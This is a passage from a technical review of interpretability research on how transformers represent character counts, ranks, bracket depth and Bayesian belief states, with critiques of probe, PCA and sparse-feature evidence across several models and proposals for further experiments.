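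In the trained models, however, the items at the ends were further apart than those in the middle. Singh argues informally that end items can drift outwards because they face only one constraint, but the proof of equal spacing already takes this into account. The training loss is a likelier cause. It doesn't stop rewarding a gap at a fixed size, so training widens each gap until the benefit no longer justifies the penalty. Widening the gap above item $k$ means moving every item beyond it, and at the optimum

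$$-\ell'(s_{k+1}-s_k) = 2\lambda\sum_{i>k}s_i ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a pair and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. For 15 equally spaced items at −7 to 7, the sum is 7 for the last gap and 28 for one next to the middle. Gaps in the middle are four times as expensive to widen, so they end up narrower. Neither argument explains why the line later deteriorates, since both describe only where training should end up.

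The evidence from a pretrained model is weak. Singh looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a correlation with rank of about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9, along the second component, and 0.41 for the months. If the twelve months were in random order, the best of three components would reach about 0.4 by chance. Months are expected to fit a line poorly anyway, since other studies have found them on a circle.

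### What may decide between a line and a curve

Of these three variables, only the learned rank is represented along a nearly straight line. One likely reason is that the model uses rank to compare two items, which requires only the sign of a difference, and a single direction can provide that. To find the token exactly three places back, or the second of eight facts, the model needs a score that peaks at one value and falls off on both sides. A dot product can produce such a score only in two or more dimensions.

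The number of values could matter just as much. A short line has room for fifteen well-separated items but not for 1,024 positions. Normalisation alone does not force a curve, because Singh's models also normalise their activations and still form a line.

The existing experiments change the task and the number of values together, so they can't separate the two explanations. One could separate them by training some small models like Singh's on 15 items and asking which item comes exactly three places later, and training others on a thousand items and asking only which of two ranks higher. The line should bend in the first case if the task determines the shape, and in the second if the number of values does.

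## Whether other models and other counts show the same shape

Most of the detail about the character-count curve comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat the measurements and have looked for the curve in open-weight models instead. Their results bear on whether other models use the same shape for the same task, and whether models use it for other ordered quantities. The two answers could differ. Many models might learn to count characters on a curve, because fixed-width text is common in training data, but represent other quantities, such as bracket depth, in some other way.

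### Line breaks in open models

The broadest replication is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). The company wrapped 1,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, at 150 characters. At each true line break, a model's prediction counted as correct if its most probable next token contained a newline.

GPT-2 models of every size got only 12 to 20% correct. Alibaba's Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters got 61 to 68%, and Google's Gemma 2 models got 71 to 78%. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Pythia-410m, a small research model, got 63.8%, while the much larger GPT-2 XL got 19.7%. T-Tech suspects the training data, which is plausible. Pythia's training data was the Pile, which includes source code, emails and court opinions, whereas GPT-2's was ordinary web pages.

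This score penalizes only missed line breaks, so a model that predicted a newline at every token would get 100%. In a separate test, Todd and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's first predicted newline came too early in 34% of cases.

For seven models, T-Tech also trained a linear probe for the character count at each layer. At the layer where the probe did best, they applied PCA to the mean activation for each count value.

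| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (Gemma 3 family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (GPT-2 family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

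The means form a compact curve in six of the seven models. The exception is GPT-2, whose 78.8% is below even the 83% for the voting model's path of right-angled steps. GPT-2 has a clean helix for token positions, so supplying a model with positions evidently doesn't automatically give it a character count.

The last column is a weak indicator of how well a model counts. Gemma-3-4B has the most compact curve but the second-worst probe. A count that a probe can read isn't enough for good line breaks either, since the probes for the two Pythia models perform about equally well but the models' line-break scores are very different.

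T-Tech then looked for sparse features that follow the count in Llama, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. Many have hill-shaped tuning curves like those in Haiku. One in Llama peaks near 62 characters, and one in Gemma peaks near 69. In Llama and Gemma, the selected features span nearly the whole curve. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their connection to position. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 features are spread over almost the entire line. GPT-2 shows this spread even though it barely counts at all, so the spread is weaker evidence than it seems.

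Todd and colleagues provide a second replication in Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe also did best at layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and three components explained 96.8% of the variance of the means. Two rotate as the count rises and the third rises almost steadily, which gives a helix. The two studies agree closely, but both measured the shape on FineWeb text wrapped at 150 characters, so they share any bias from that choice.

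An ideal helix also accounts for 69% of the variance of individual tokens in a three-dimensional subspace. This is better evidence for a helix than a plot of means, although the subspace comes from probes trained to predict the three coordinates of a helix, which favours a good fit.

### Three components or six

Six components are needed to capture 95% of the variance in Haiku's representation of the count, while three or four are enough in most of the open models. The simplest explanation may be that the open models count less precisely.

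If counts are spread evenly from 0 to 150, an $R^2$ of 0.791 corresponds to a typical error of about 20 characters, compared with roughly 4 for the linear probe on Haiku. Miscounting blurs the per-value means, and a larger error like this one blurs them much more. If all the error came from normally distributed miscounts, a wave that repeats twice per line would keep about a quarter of its height and 6% of its variance. The finer bends would almost vanish from the means, even if the underlying curve had six dimensions.

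A linear probe can't make full use of a curved representation, so part of its error comes from the probe rather than from imprecision in the model. Llama's curve could also be simpler because coarse counting requires less resolution. Either way, the difference between three components in Llama and six in Haiku doesn't necessarily mean that the two models use different designs.

The single line width is another possible cause. On 150-character lines, a token at count 120 always has 30 characters left, so the means combine the count with anything the model represents about the approaching boundary. Gurnee and colleagues used widths from 15 to 150, which lets them separate the count from the number of characters left. Without repeating the measurement at several widths, it is hard to say whether a single width adds components or hides them.

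T-Tech also contrasts Haiku, where the count is readable in the first layers, with the open models, none of which has its best layer among the first two. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Llama's best layer, layer 5, is only about a sixth of the way through its 32 layers, and Gemma-2-9B's, layer 11, is about a quarter of the way through its 42. Every model with a good count has its best layer before the middle of the network. Only Gemma-3-4B, whose best layer is 18 of 34, is clearly late.

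### What a period of 155 characters shows

T-Tech found that the points make one full turn in the plane of the first two components every 154.7 characters in Llama, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B, 155.1 in Gemma-2-9B and 177.1 in GPT-2. Todd and colleagues got 154.8 for Llama. The similar periods don't necessarily mean that several models have learned the same frequency, like the period of ten in circles for decimal digits.

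But the period is close to the line length, as it would be for any curve that goes around about once between the first and last counts. The path of right-angled steps has no periodic structure, yet the same calculation gives it a period of about 184 characters on a 150-character line. A constant rate of rotation fits its angles with an $R^2$ of 0.98, as it does for Llama. So neither the period nor the good fit is evidence of a circular code.

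Llama's curve comes closer to closing than this path does. Its third component rises steadily, whereas in the path the first component rises steadily and the third goes up and down. So smoothness alone probably doesn't explain Llama's helix. The direction of rotation is arbitrary, because PCA determines each component only up to its sign, and flipping one sign reverses the rotation. T-Tech's report that Gemma-2-9B rotates clockwise and Llama anticlockwise is therefore not evidence of a difference between the models.

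Wrapping the same text at 80 characters would be a better test. If the period is a fixed number of characters, an 80-character line should cover about half of the circle. If the model instead stores the fraction of the line that is full, the line should cover the whole circle. When Todd and colleagues removed the three main directions from Llama's layer 5, line breaks got worse at every width they tested, which hints that the model stores the character count.

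### The late spiral in Gemma 3 4B

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters and averaged Gemma 3 4B's activations at each count. In early layers the averages look like a line with a compressed end, so high counts are hard to tell apart. At layers 18 and 22 they form a smooth spiral, and by layer 26 the curve has additional grooves. This fits with T-Tech's probe, which did best at layer 18 in this model. Because the widths vary, the spiral can't result from wrapping at a single width.

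It is less clear which activations form the spiral. The main text describes averages of the residual stream, but the plot's caption describes averages of MLP neuron activations. This matters because neurons with hill-shaped tuning curves trace a curved path whatever the shape in the residual stream.

The count's subspace affects line breaks more strongly in layers 0 to 5, where there is no spiral. In the later layers, silencing neurons with hill-shaped tuning curves lowers newline accuracy only slightly. One possible explanation is that removing the count early also removes it from every later layer, while removing it late may come after attention heads have already used it. In that case, the larger effect in early layers would not show which shape is useful. Another is that the early, nearly straight representation is good enough for comparing the count with the line width, and the spiral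 adds little.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by keeping only the best single direction for the count at layer 18 and deleting the others. If the model still placed line breaks accurately, it wouldn't need the bends at that layer.

The same study's result on feature tiling is more encouraging. Its features come from a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output. Of the eight clearest hill-shaped features at layer 20, seven match a single neuron that peaks at the same count, although the correlations between their tuning curves range from 0.44 to 0.98. A transcoder could in principle impose its own tiling on a smooth curve, but the neurons are part of the model itself, so at least some of the tiling must be present in Gemma.

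### Counting down in other units

Dunefsky and colleagues found three countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that are the closest match to Haiku outside line breaking. To test whether these heads treat different kinds of length alike, they compared the heads' keys for random strings, DNA sequences and requested numbers of words. They matched each length of one kind to the length of another kind with the most similar key. The matched lengths lie close to a straight line, with $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97, so the model seems to store all three kinds on a shared scale, with a fixed conversion rate between units.

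They also report ringing in the similarity between queries and keys, but this part of the match is less convincing. They subtracted the mean before computing cosine similarities, and after that subtraction even the path of right-angled steps shows a small rise. The similarity between its first point and later ones falls to −0.61 about three quarters of the way along, then rises to −0.5 at the end. This path can't reproduce the rise in Haiku, where the similarity goes back above zero. The alignment of positions with lengths in two of the three heads is better evidence that the models share a mechanism.

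To find other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from the heads' outputs and ran them on 10,000 samples from the Pile and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes were active near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, cryptographic hashes, DNA sequences and the cells of text tables, and also while a model wrote haikus or listed coin tosses. They chose these examples by hand after a language model had labelled the candidates, so the list shows the range of uses but not how common they are. They also did not examine the geometry in each case.

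*How Much is Left?* (2026) studies a count that no text contains, the number of tokens left in the model's own answer. On school-level maths problems, a linear probe on Qwen3-32B was off by 33 tokens on average, compared with 86 for always guessing the median. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's error was about half that of the median guess. These results do not establish the shape of the representation.

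### Brackets, tables, indentation and numbers

Bassi and Tomar made the most direct attempt to extend the Haiku findings to other ordered variables. They studied four tasks, one of which has two variables, in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B:

- how many brackets are open;
- the row and column of a cell in a table;
- the indentation level of Python code;
- the order of magnitude of a number.

For each variable, they trained probes and applied PCA to the per-value means. They also measured the distances among these means before and after applying each attention head's query weights. The head's twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so a score near 0 means that the head preserves the arrangement. In the Gemma models, they called a sparse feature selective if its peak activity was more than three times its average across the values.

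| Variable | Held-out probe score | Components for 90% of variance | Highest twist (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-4B) | Selective features among top 20 (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth, 0–10 | 53–57% | 1 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.13 | 15, 9 |
| Table column, 0–8 | 98–99.6% | 1 | not given | not given |
| Indentation, 0–5 | 94–95% | 2–3 | 0.21, 0.33, 0.80 | 7, 8 |
| Table row, 0–14 | 75–82% | 1–4 | 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 | 8, 10 |
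| Order of magnitude, 0–8 | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 0.21, 0.29, 0.72 | 12, 10 |

Bassi and Tomar tentatively propose that a manifold's shape depends on where the information comes from. On their account, a model can read bracket depth and table column from the token itself, so these variables form clean one-dimensional manifolds from the embedding onwards. Rows and indentation require information from other tokens and need more dimensions, which attention heads have to construct. Magnitude requires an understanding of the number and has no clean shape.

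"One-dimensional" refers to the intrinsic dimension in the Haiku study but to the number of components here. If one component holds nearly all the variance, the means lie almost on a straight line, which doesn't replicate Haiku's curve. The proposed classification also wouldn't predict that Haiku's count forms a clean curve, because that count depends on every token since the last newline.

### Why bracket depth is a doubtful case

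A bracket's depth depends on the text before it, not on the token alone. A closing bracket lowers the depth by one, but it can leave no brackets open or five. Likewise, a table separator's column depends on how many separators precede it in the row. If the token alone determined depth, probes should do well on held-out text, but the bracket probes score at least 99% on their training data and only 53 to 57% on held-out data. Bassi and Tomar attribute the gap to accidental links between particular tokens and depths in the training set, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the token encodes the depth.

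The apparent one-dimensional manifold may also be two clusters, one for text outside brackets and one for text inside them. In Gemma-2-2B, the means for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while the mean for depth 0 is far from them. PCA would then find one dominant component whether or not the other depths were in order. If ten of the eleven means were equally far from one another, with no order, and depth 0 were seven times as far from each of them as they are from one another, the first component would still hold about 91% of the variance.

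Two clusters would also explain the low twist scores. Ten of the 55 distances between the means would be long and the other 45 short, and most linear maps would preserve that pattern. A low score would then be no evidence of whether the depths from 1 to 10 are in order.

The three sparse features that Bassi and Tomar plot don't settle whether depth has the same shape. One detects depth 0, one rises with depth, and one peaks at the maximum depth. All three could separate the ends of the range without distinguishing the depths in the middle, where Haiku's features are most informative.

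A model can handle brackets well without an accurate count of how many are open. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies two-layer transformers trained on sequences with at least 20 types of bracket. The correct closing bracket depends on which bracket was opened last. Depth, the number of brackets still open, was readable from the activations, but removing its subspace hardly affected the predictions. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random connection. These models are tiny, however, and the paper also reports signs that the depth directions help attention find the right bracket.

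### The other variables and the differences between models

The remaining results depend heavily on the model and layer. In Qwen3-4B, the first component's share of the variance changes widely across layers for bracket depth, indentation, table rows and even magnitude. Its lowest value is between 37 and 65%, depending on the variable, and its highest is at least 95% for all four, so each would count as one-dimensional at some layer. For indentation and table rows, the share jumps in the middle layers.

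A sudden jump in several unrelated variables suggests a common cause, possibly the first token of the text. Its vector can be far longer than the others, as it is in LLaMA-7B, and Dunefsky and colleagues left it out of their search because its probe activations were abnormally high. The first token usually has a depth, row and indentation of 0, so including it in the averages could pull the mean for 0 far from the other means and create a dominant component. Repeating the analysis without first tokens would show whether this happened.

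Indentation in Qwen3-4B is a more promising case. Its strongly twisting heads keep the levels roughly in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77. With only six levels, about one random order in ten would do as well, so a single head would be weak evidence, but several heads are unlikely to all do this well by chance. The Gemma models twist indentation much less, even though their probes are equally accurate. Bassi and Tomar suggest that Qwen's position encoding or attention design may be responsible. No sparse autoencoder was available for Qwen3-4B, so they couldn't check whether the model with the strongest twisting also has tiled features.

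The negative result for magnitude may come from the labels. Grouping numbers by power of ten puts 1,000 and 9,999 together and separates 999 from 1,000. It also averages away any shape that depends on the digits, such as the circles for units digits that other researchers have found. Many four-digit numbers in web text are years, so their mean may partly represent dates. Needing four or five components isn't unusual, since a path of nine points with equal steps at right angles needs four. Bassi and Tomar also count the lack of steadily rising or falling features against magnitude, but Haiku's count features rise and fall too, so the erratic tuning curves are a stronger objection.

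Table columns are the count most worth following up. Probes identify the column almost perfectly on held-out tables, so the column means can't all overlap the way the bracket-depth means seem to. Plotting the similarities between all nine columns would show whether neighbouring columns are alike. Testing tables with varied cell contents would show whether the model counts separators or recognises what each column usually contains.

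## Uncertain states: beliefs as points in a simplex

A character count has one correct value at every token. When the tokens leave the state uncertain, a transformer has to track a belief state instead, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. Researchers therefore look for a set of points in a simplex. For small artificial processes, they can calculate where every point belongs before training a model.

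### Updating a belief by hand

A hidden Markov model is a random process with states that an observer can't see. At each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities. The process described at the start, which repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random digit, is a simple example.

Much of the research on beliefs uses a process called Mess3. It has three tokens, A, B and C, and three states, which can have the same names. In the version that Shai and colleagues used in 2024, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then emits the token that matches its new state 85% of the time and each of the other two 7.5% of the time. The chance that it stays in its state and emits the matching token is therefore 76.5%. As *towards understanding the representation of belief state* points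 out, this means a token typically appears about three times before another interrupts it.

An ideal observer updates the belief $\eta$, a list of three probabilities, with Bayes' rule:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf 1}.$$

The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting token $x$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

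Suppose the observer starts with a third on each state and sees an A. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is a B, the calculation has three steps:

1. Allow for a possible move. Each probability $p$ becomes $0.05 + 0.85p$, which gives (0.773, 0.114, 0.114).
2. Multiply by each state's chance of emitting a B, which is 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075. The result is (0.058, 0.097, 0.009).
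3. Divide by the sum, 0.163. The new belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

State B is now the most likely, but state A still has more than a third of the probability, because a process in state A sometimes emits a B. A second A would have given (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). Even an endless run of As can't raise the probability of state A above 98.9%, since the process may have moved at the last step.

Each token shrinks the whole triangle of beliefs into a smaller triangle near one corner. After an A, every possible belief lies in a triangle with corners (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and (0.374, 0.033, 0.593), which has about 35% of the original area. B and C do the same near their own corners. Each possible next token shrinks all three triangles again, giving nine, and $n$ tokens give $3^n$. Plotting the beliefs for all long sequences therefore produces a fractal.

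### A linear map from activations to beliefs

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They ran it on every possible input up to its limit of ten tokens, then used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the residual stream after the last layer. The two-dimensional projection of the activations closely resembles the fractal. The mean squared error is 0.0004, so a typical probability is off by about 0.02. For comparison, always giving each state a probability of one third produces an error of 0.13 on the belief after a single token.

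The fractal appeared gradually over training as the regression error fell, so neither the architecture nor the random starting weights can explain the result. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about equally well on the other 80%. After the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the best linear map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so regression can't produce this fractal from arbitrary 64-dimensional data.

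A second process, Random–Random–XOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has five hidden states, and an observer can hold 36 different beliefs about them. Many of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next token. For example, an observer who knows that the second random bit is due expects 0 and 1 equally, whatever the first bit was. But the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third.

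No single layer of this model contained all the beliefs in linear form, and the last layer represented them poorly, but a linear map from all layers together recovered them well. Shai and colleagues plausibly suggest that the last layer needs only the next-token prediction, so the model can drop other distinctions by then, provided that earlier layers keep them for use at later positions. However, combining the layers gives the regression about four times as many inputs, and the shuffled and held-out controls are for Mess3, so this result is less secure.

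### Is the result surprising?

Critics object that any good predictor of these sequences must somehow encode the probabilities of the hidden states, so finding them in the activations shows little. For Mess3, this objection has a precise form. If the current probability of state A is $\eta_A$, the probability that the next token is an A is

$$0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_A,$$

and the same formula holds for B and C. A linear readout of the next-token probabilities is therefore also a linear readout of the beliefs. The fractal adds nothing to the argument, because it follows from Bayes' rule and would appear in any accurate record of the probabilities.

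Shai and colleagues reply that in Random–Random–XOR, distances between the represented beliefs match distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but match those between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The model therefore stores more than its next prediction. They also reply that accuracy doesn't require a linear code. A hand-built transformer solves Random–Random–XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so it is an empirical finding that training produces a linear code.

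The second reply seems stronger, because a critic can accept that a good predictor has to remember more than the next token. This reply applies even to Mess3. The scores that the unembedding computes from the last layer are logarithms of the next-token probabilities, up to a shared constant. Accurate prediction guarantees only that these logarithms are linearly readable. A linear map from the scores that is right at the corners of the triangle would place the belief (0.5, 0.5, 0) at (0.57, 0.57, −0.14), outside the triangle. The small regression error suggests that the model stores something closer to the probabilities.

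Neither reply shows how the model performs the updates, which Shai and colleagues did not test.

### What attention can compute in parallel

Bayes' rule is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before. An attention head has no previous belief to start from and instead adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, ask what the best such sum would be. Their answer starts from the belief $\pi$ that an observer holds before seeing any tokens and adds a separate correction for each token $x_s$:

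$$\hat\eta_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big(\Pr(\text{state at } d \mid x_s) - \pi\big).$$

Each correction is the change its token would make to the belief about the current state if the observer had seen no other token. In Mess3, the correction points towards that token's corner. It is smaller for tokens further back, because the state may have changed since. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the correction for a token $n$ places back is $(1-3x)^n$ times its original size.

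The table compares the two methods for $x = 0.15$ and a 60% chance of emitting the matching token, one of the settings in the study. The corrections shrink by a factor of 0.55 per token.

| Tokens seen | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) |
| A, B | (0.32, 0.51, 0.17) | (0.35, 0.53, 0.13) |
| A, A | (0.73, 0.13, 0.13) | (0.75, 0.13, 0.13) |
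| A long run of As | (0.82, 0.09, 0.09) | (0.93, 0.04, 0.04) |

The sum overstates certainty after a long run of As because it counts every A in full, although later As add little information beyond the earlier ones. The sums for all sequences, when plotted, form a different fractal from the exact beliefs.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this different fractal in single-layer transformers. After attention, the activations match the sum of corrections. The head's OV circuit writes one of three vectors, which point to the corners of a triangle, and the attention weights fall by a nearly constant factor per token, regardless of what the tokens are. The MLP then transforms this fractal into the one for the exact beliefs. It can do this at each position separately because attention has already combined the information from the whole sequence.

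The theory also predicts that one head isn't enough when $x$ is greater than 1/3, because $1-3x$ is then negative and the corrections alternate in sign. At $x = 0.5$, the process leaves its state at every step, so an A one step back is evidence against state A now. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't subtract one token's vector while adding another's. In the experiments, models with one head learned a distorted triangle in this setting, while models with two heads learned the correct one, with the heads writing vectors in opposite directions.

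This intermediate shape is a better answer to the critics than the original fractal. An accurate predictor must end up with the right probabilities, but it could reach them without first passing through this particular set of overconfident ones. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the shape from the limits of attention. But their theory fits best when the chance of emitting the matching token is between 20% and 60%. It also predicts the wrong sign for the token embeddings at the first two positions, its details break down in layers with many heads, and it doesn't explain how the MLP's correction works.

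### Storing independent parts separately

A simplex for $n$ states has $n-1$ dimensions. Shai and colleagues note that for natural language, or even a realistic board game, the simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A model could use fewer dimensions if the process consists of parts that it can track separately.

Three independent processes with three states each have $3^3 = 27$ joint states, so a belief about the combination needs 26 dimensions. Separate beliefs about each process need only two dimensions each, or six in total. For $N$ such processes, the joint belief needs $3^N-1$ dimensions and the separate beliefs need $2N$ in total.

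Storing the parts separately loses no information as long as they are independent, because the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities. The joint beliefs form a curved surface with an intrinsic dimension of 6 that spans all 26 dimensions of the larger simplex. Separate storage flattens this surface, reducing its embedding dimension to 6.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, give the condition under which this works. For every token $x$, the matrix in Bayes' rule has to split into one factor per part:

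$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \dots \otimes T_N^{(x)}.$$

Given the observed token, each part must therefore evolve independently of the others' hidden states, though the parts can still influence one another through the tokens. Under this condition, if the initial belief is a product of separate beliefs about each part, it remains a product after every update.

The condition fails, for example, when a token reveals only whether two fair coins match. After the token "match", each coin is still equally likely to show heads or tails, so the separate beliefs about each coin don't change. But the observer now knows that the coins show the same side, which separate beliefs can't represent.

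To test whether transformers represent beliefs about independent processes jointly or separately, Shai and colleagues combined five processes, three of them Mess3 and two of a related type that emits four different tokens. They gave each of the 432 possible combinations of outputs its own token with an arbitrary number, so nothing in the input showed that a token had parts. A joint belief about all five processes would need 242 dimensions, or 135 to capture 95% of the variance, while five separate beliefs need 10 in total. At the start of training, the activations of a model with a 120-dimensional residual stream needed about 100 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance. By the end, they needed 11. A model with a 480-dimensional stream also represented the processes separately, even though it had room for all 242 dimensions.

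Each part had its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly at right angles to the others, much as Haiku separates the remaining characters from the length of the next word. The separation wasn't perfect, since the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14 but together they spanned only 12.

The output layer directly favors this structure. The probability of a five-part token is a product of five factors, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The scores the unembedding must produce therefore vary in at most 12 dimensions, two for each three-token part and three for each four-token part. A count of 11 dimensions is also close to this limit, so near the output, low dimension alone can't distinguish separate beliefs from separate predictions. The more specific evidence is that linear regression recovers each part's belief geometry.

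Shai and colleagues then broke the independence condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. The observer can't tell which tokens are real, and each token is informative about either all five parts or none, so the beliefs about the parts become correlated. With 20% random tokens, the model roughly kept the separate representation throughout training, although this made it somewhat less accurate. With more noise, the models' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps and only later expanded to store the correlations.

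They interpret this as a built-in bias toward representing the parts separately. The results do show that models learn the separate beliefs first, but the reason may be simpler: training tends to pick up the largest gains first, and beliefs about single parts probably improve predictions more than correlations between the parts do. One could test this by designing a process in which the correlations matter more.

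### Interacting agents

Independent parts are a convenient special case, since the parts of real systems usually affect one another. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that respond to each other. Each agent has a hidden memory, and its actions depend on that memory and on its perceptions, which are the other agent's actions.

Even with such a loop, an observer can track each agent's memory separately if the tokens show all the actions, because each agent affects the other only through those actions. The belief about one of the agents must also cover the action that agent has just chosen, which appears only in the next token.

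In a transformer trained on two such agents, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Replacing the stored belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to those that are correct for the new belief. This didn't work for every process tested.

Ehrlich and colleagues also simulated a game of telephone in which each agent hears only the previous one. Separate beliefs about $N$ agents need $8N$ dimensions, while a joint belief needs $9^N-1$. For five agents, that is 40 dimensions versus 59,048. The practical difference is smaller because most of the joint belief's dimensions carry little variance. Joint beliefs about three, four and five agents would need 19, 52 and 124 components to capture 95% of the variance. For the trained models, the number was within one of that for separate beliefs,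 which for five agents is about a tenth of the joint number.

Hiding part of the interaction can make prediction harder and raise the dimension of the beliefs. In one process, separate beliefs fill 8 dimensions if the tokens show both agents' actions. If the tokens show only one agent's actions, the observer has to infer the other's, so the beliefs become correlated and the dimension rises to about 22. The dimension also rose in trained models but was higher in both cases, on average 16 with all actions visible and 27 with some hidden.

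Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of tokens can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. This makes the theory general, but such a description exists even where there are no agents. The description needs fewer dimensions only if the agents are small, and a process may have several such descriptions. It is an open question which one a transformer would learn.

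### The search in natural text

All these experiments use small models and artificial processes with known states. If large language models also divide the world into parts, their activations should contain many small simplices, one for each uncertain variable. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for these simplices in Google's Gemma-2-9B.

Levinson started with the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 and grouped those whose directions lie in a common low-dimensional subspace. Levinson then trained a small network to describe each group's activations as mixtures of a few points, the corners of a possible simplex. This produced 13 candidates, 11 with three corners and two with four. Automatically generated labels link them to variables such as grammatical person, formality and the syntactic role of a word. On a toy model with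 five known parts, the same procedure found all five, but the groups explained on average only 61% of the variance in the beliefs.

Sparse features can produce a false simplex by tiling. Three features that respond to different kinds of text will look like three corners, even if the model never represents a mixture of them. Levinson therefore tested whether a token's position in the simplex predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 candidates passed in at least one region, near the corners or in the interior, and two passed in both. In the clearest case, position explained 61% of the variance near the corners, compared with 54% for the best feature. None of the three control groups of randomly chosen features passed in either region.

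Levinson concludes that the test rules out tiling for these five groups. That seems too strong, because tiling features could also pass a test that only requires beating the best single feature. The ten count features in Haiku tile a curve, and each is informative only on its own stretch, so a position that combines all ten would beat the best of them, even though the count isn't a belief about three states. A stricter test would compare the position in the simplex with a regression on all features in the group.

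The control groups can't settle the matter either, because there are only three. If passing were unrelated to whether a group was real, and five of the 16 groups passed, all three controls would still fail 29% of the time. The very small p-values that Levinson reports for single groups don't make up for the lack of controls, because they come from comparing 50 predicted tokens on the same samples of text.

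The evidence from interventions is weaker. Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's label. The group for grammatical person, which had also passed the prediction test near the corners, scored highest at 0.42, but one of the control groups scored 0.36. In the interior of the triangle, where a mixture should matter most, the position predicted nothing and the best single feature did better. One corner, supposedly for text that addresses the reader, seems to be a default where most of the text ends up.

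Levinson doesn't claim to have confirmed that any of the groups represents a belief, and argues that confirmation would require natural text in which the hidden variable is known. A partial test may be possible without knowing that variable. A belief has to follow an update rule, so the next position in the simplex should depend only on the current position and the new token. Researchers could fit such a rule to a candidate group and check whether adding earlier tokens improves its predictions. If it does, the group's position isn't a complete belief state by itself.

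## Definite states: cyclic counters, group products and walks on graphs

When the inputs determine the state exactly, a model needs only one point per state. The best arrangement of these points depends on how the inputs turn one state into another. In the most studied tasks, the inputs come from a group, a collection of reversible changes in which any change followed by another is again in the collection. The rearrangements of five objects are an example. If $x_t$ is the change at step $t$, the state is the running product

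$$q_t = q_{t-1}x_t = x_1x_2\cdots x_t .$$

The state is itself a member of the group. The order DBCAE, for instance, corresponds to the rearrangement that produces it from ABCDE.

### Why a group gives a regular figure

Suppose a model assigns each change $x$ a rotation $R_x$, and rotating by $R_x$ and then $R_y$ has the same effect as $R_{xy}$. The model can then choose a starting vector $w$ and represent each state and its update as

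$$v_q = wR_q, \qquad v_{qx} = v_qR_x .$$

The same linear map works for every state. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, and for any two states, a rotation takes one to the other, so the figure looks the same from each of its points.

For a running sum modulo 10, adding 1 can be represented as a rotation by 36 degrees. The ten totals then form a regular decagon, with 9 next to 0. The same kind of rotation moves the character count along its curve, but here the loop closes exactly. Other angles also work, but they can put different totals at the same point. With a rotation of 72 degrees, 3 and 8 share a point, and with 180 degrees, the point shows only whether the total is odd or even. Together, these two codes distinguish all ten totals using three dimensions.

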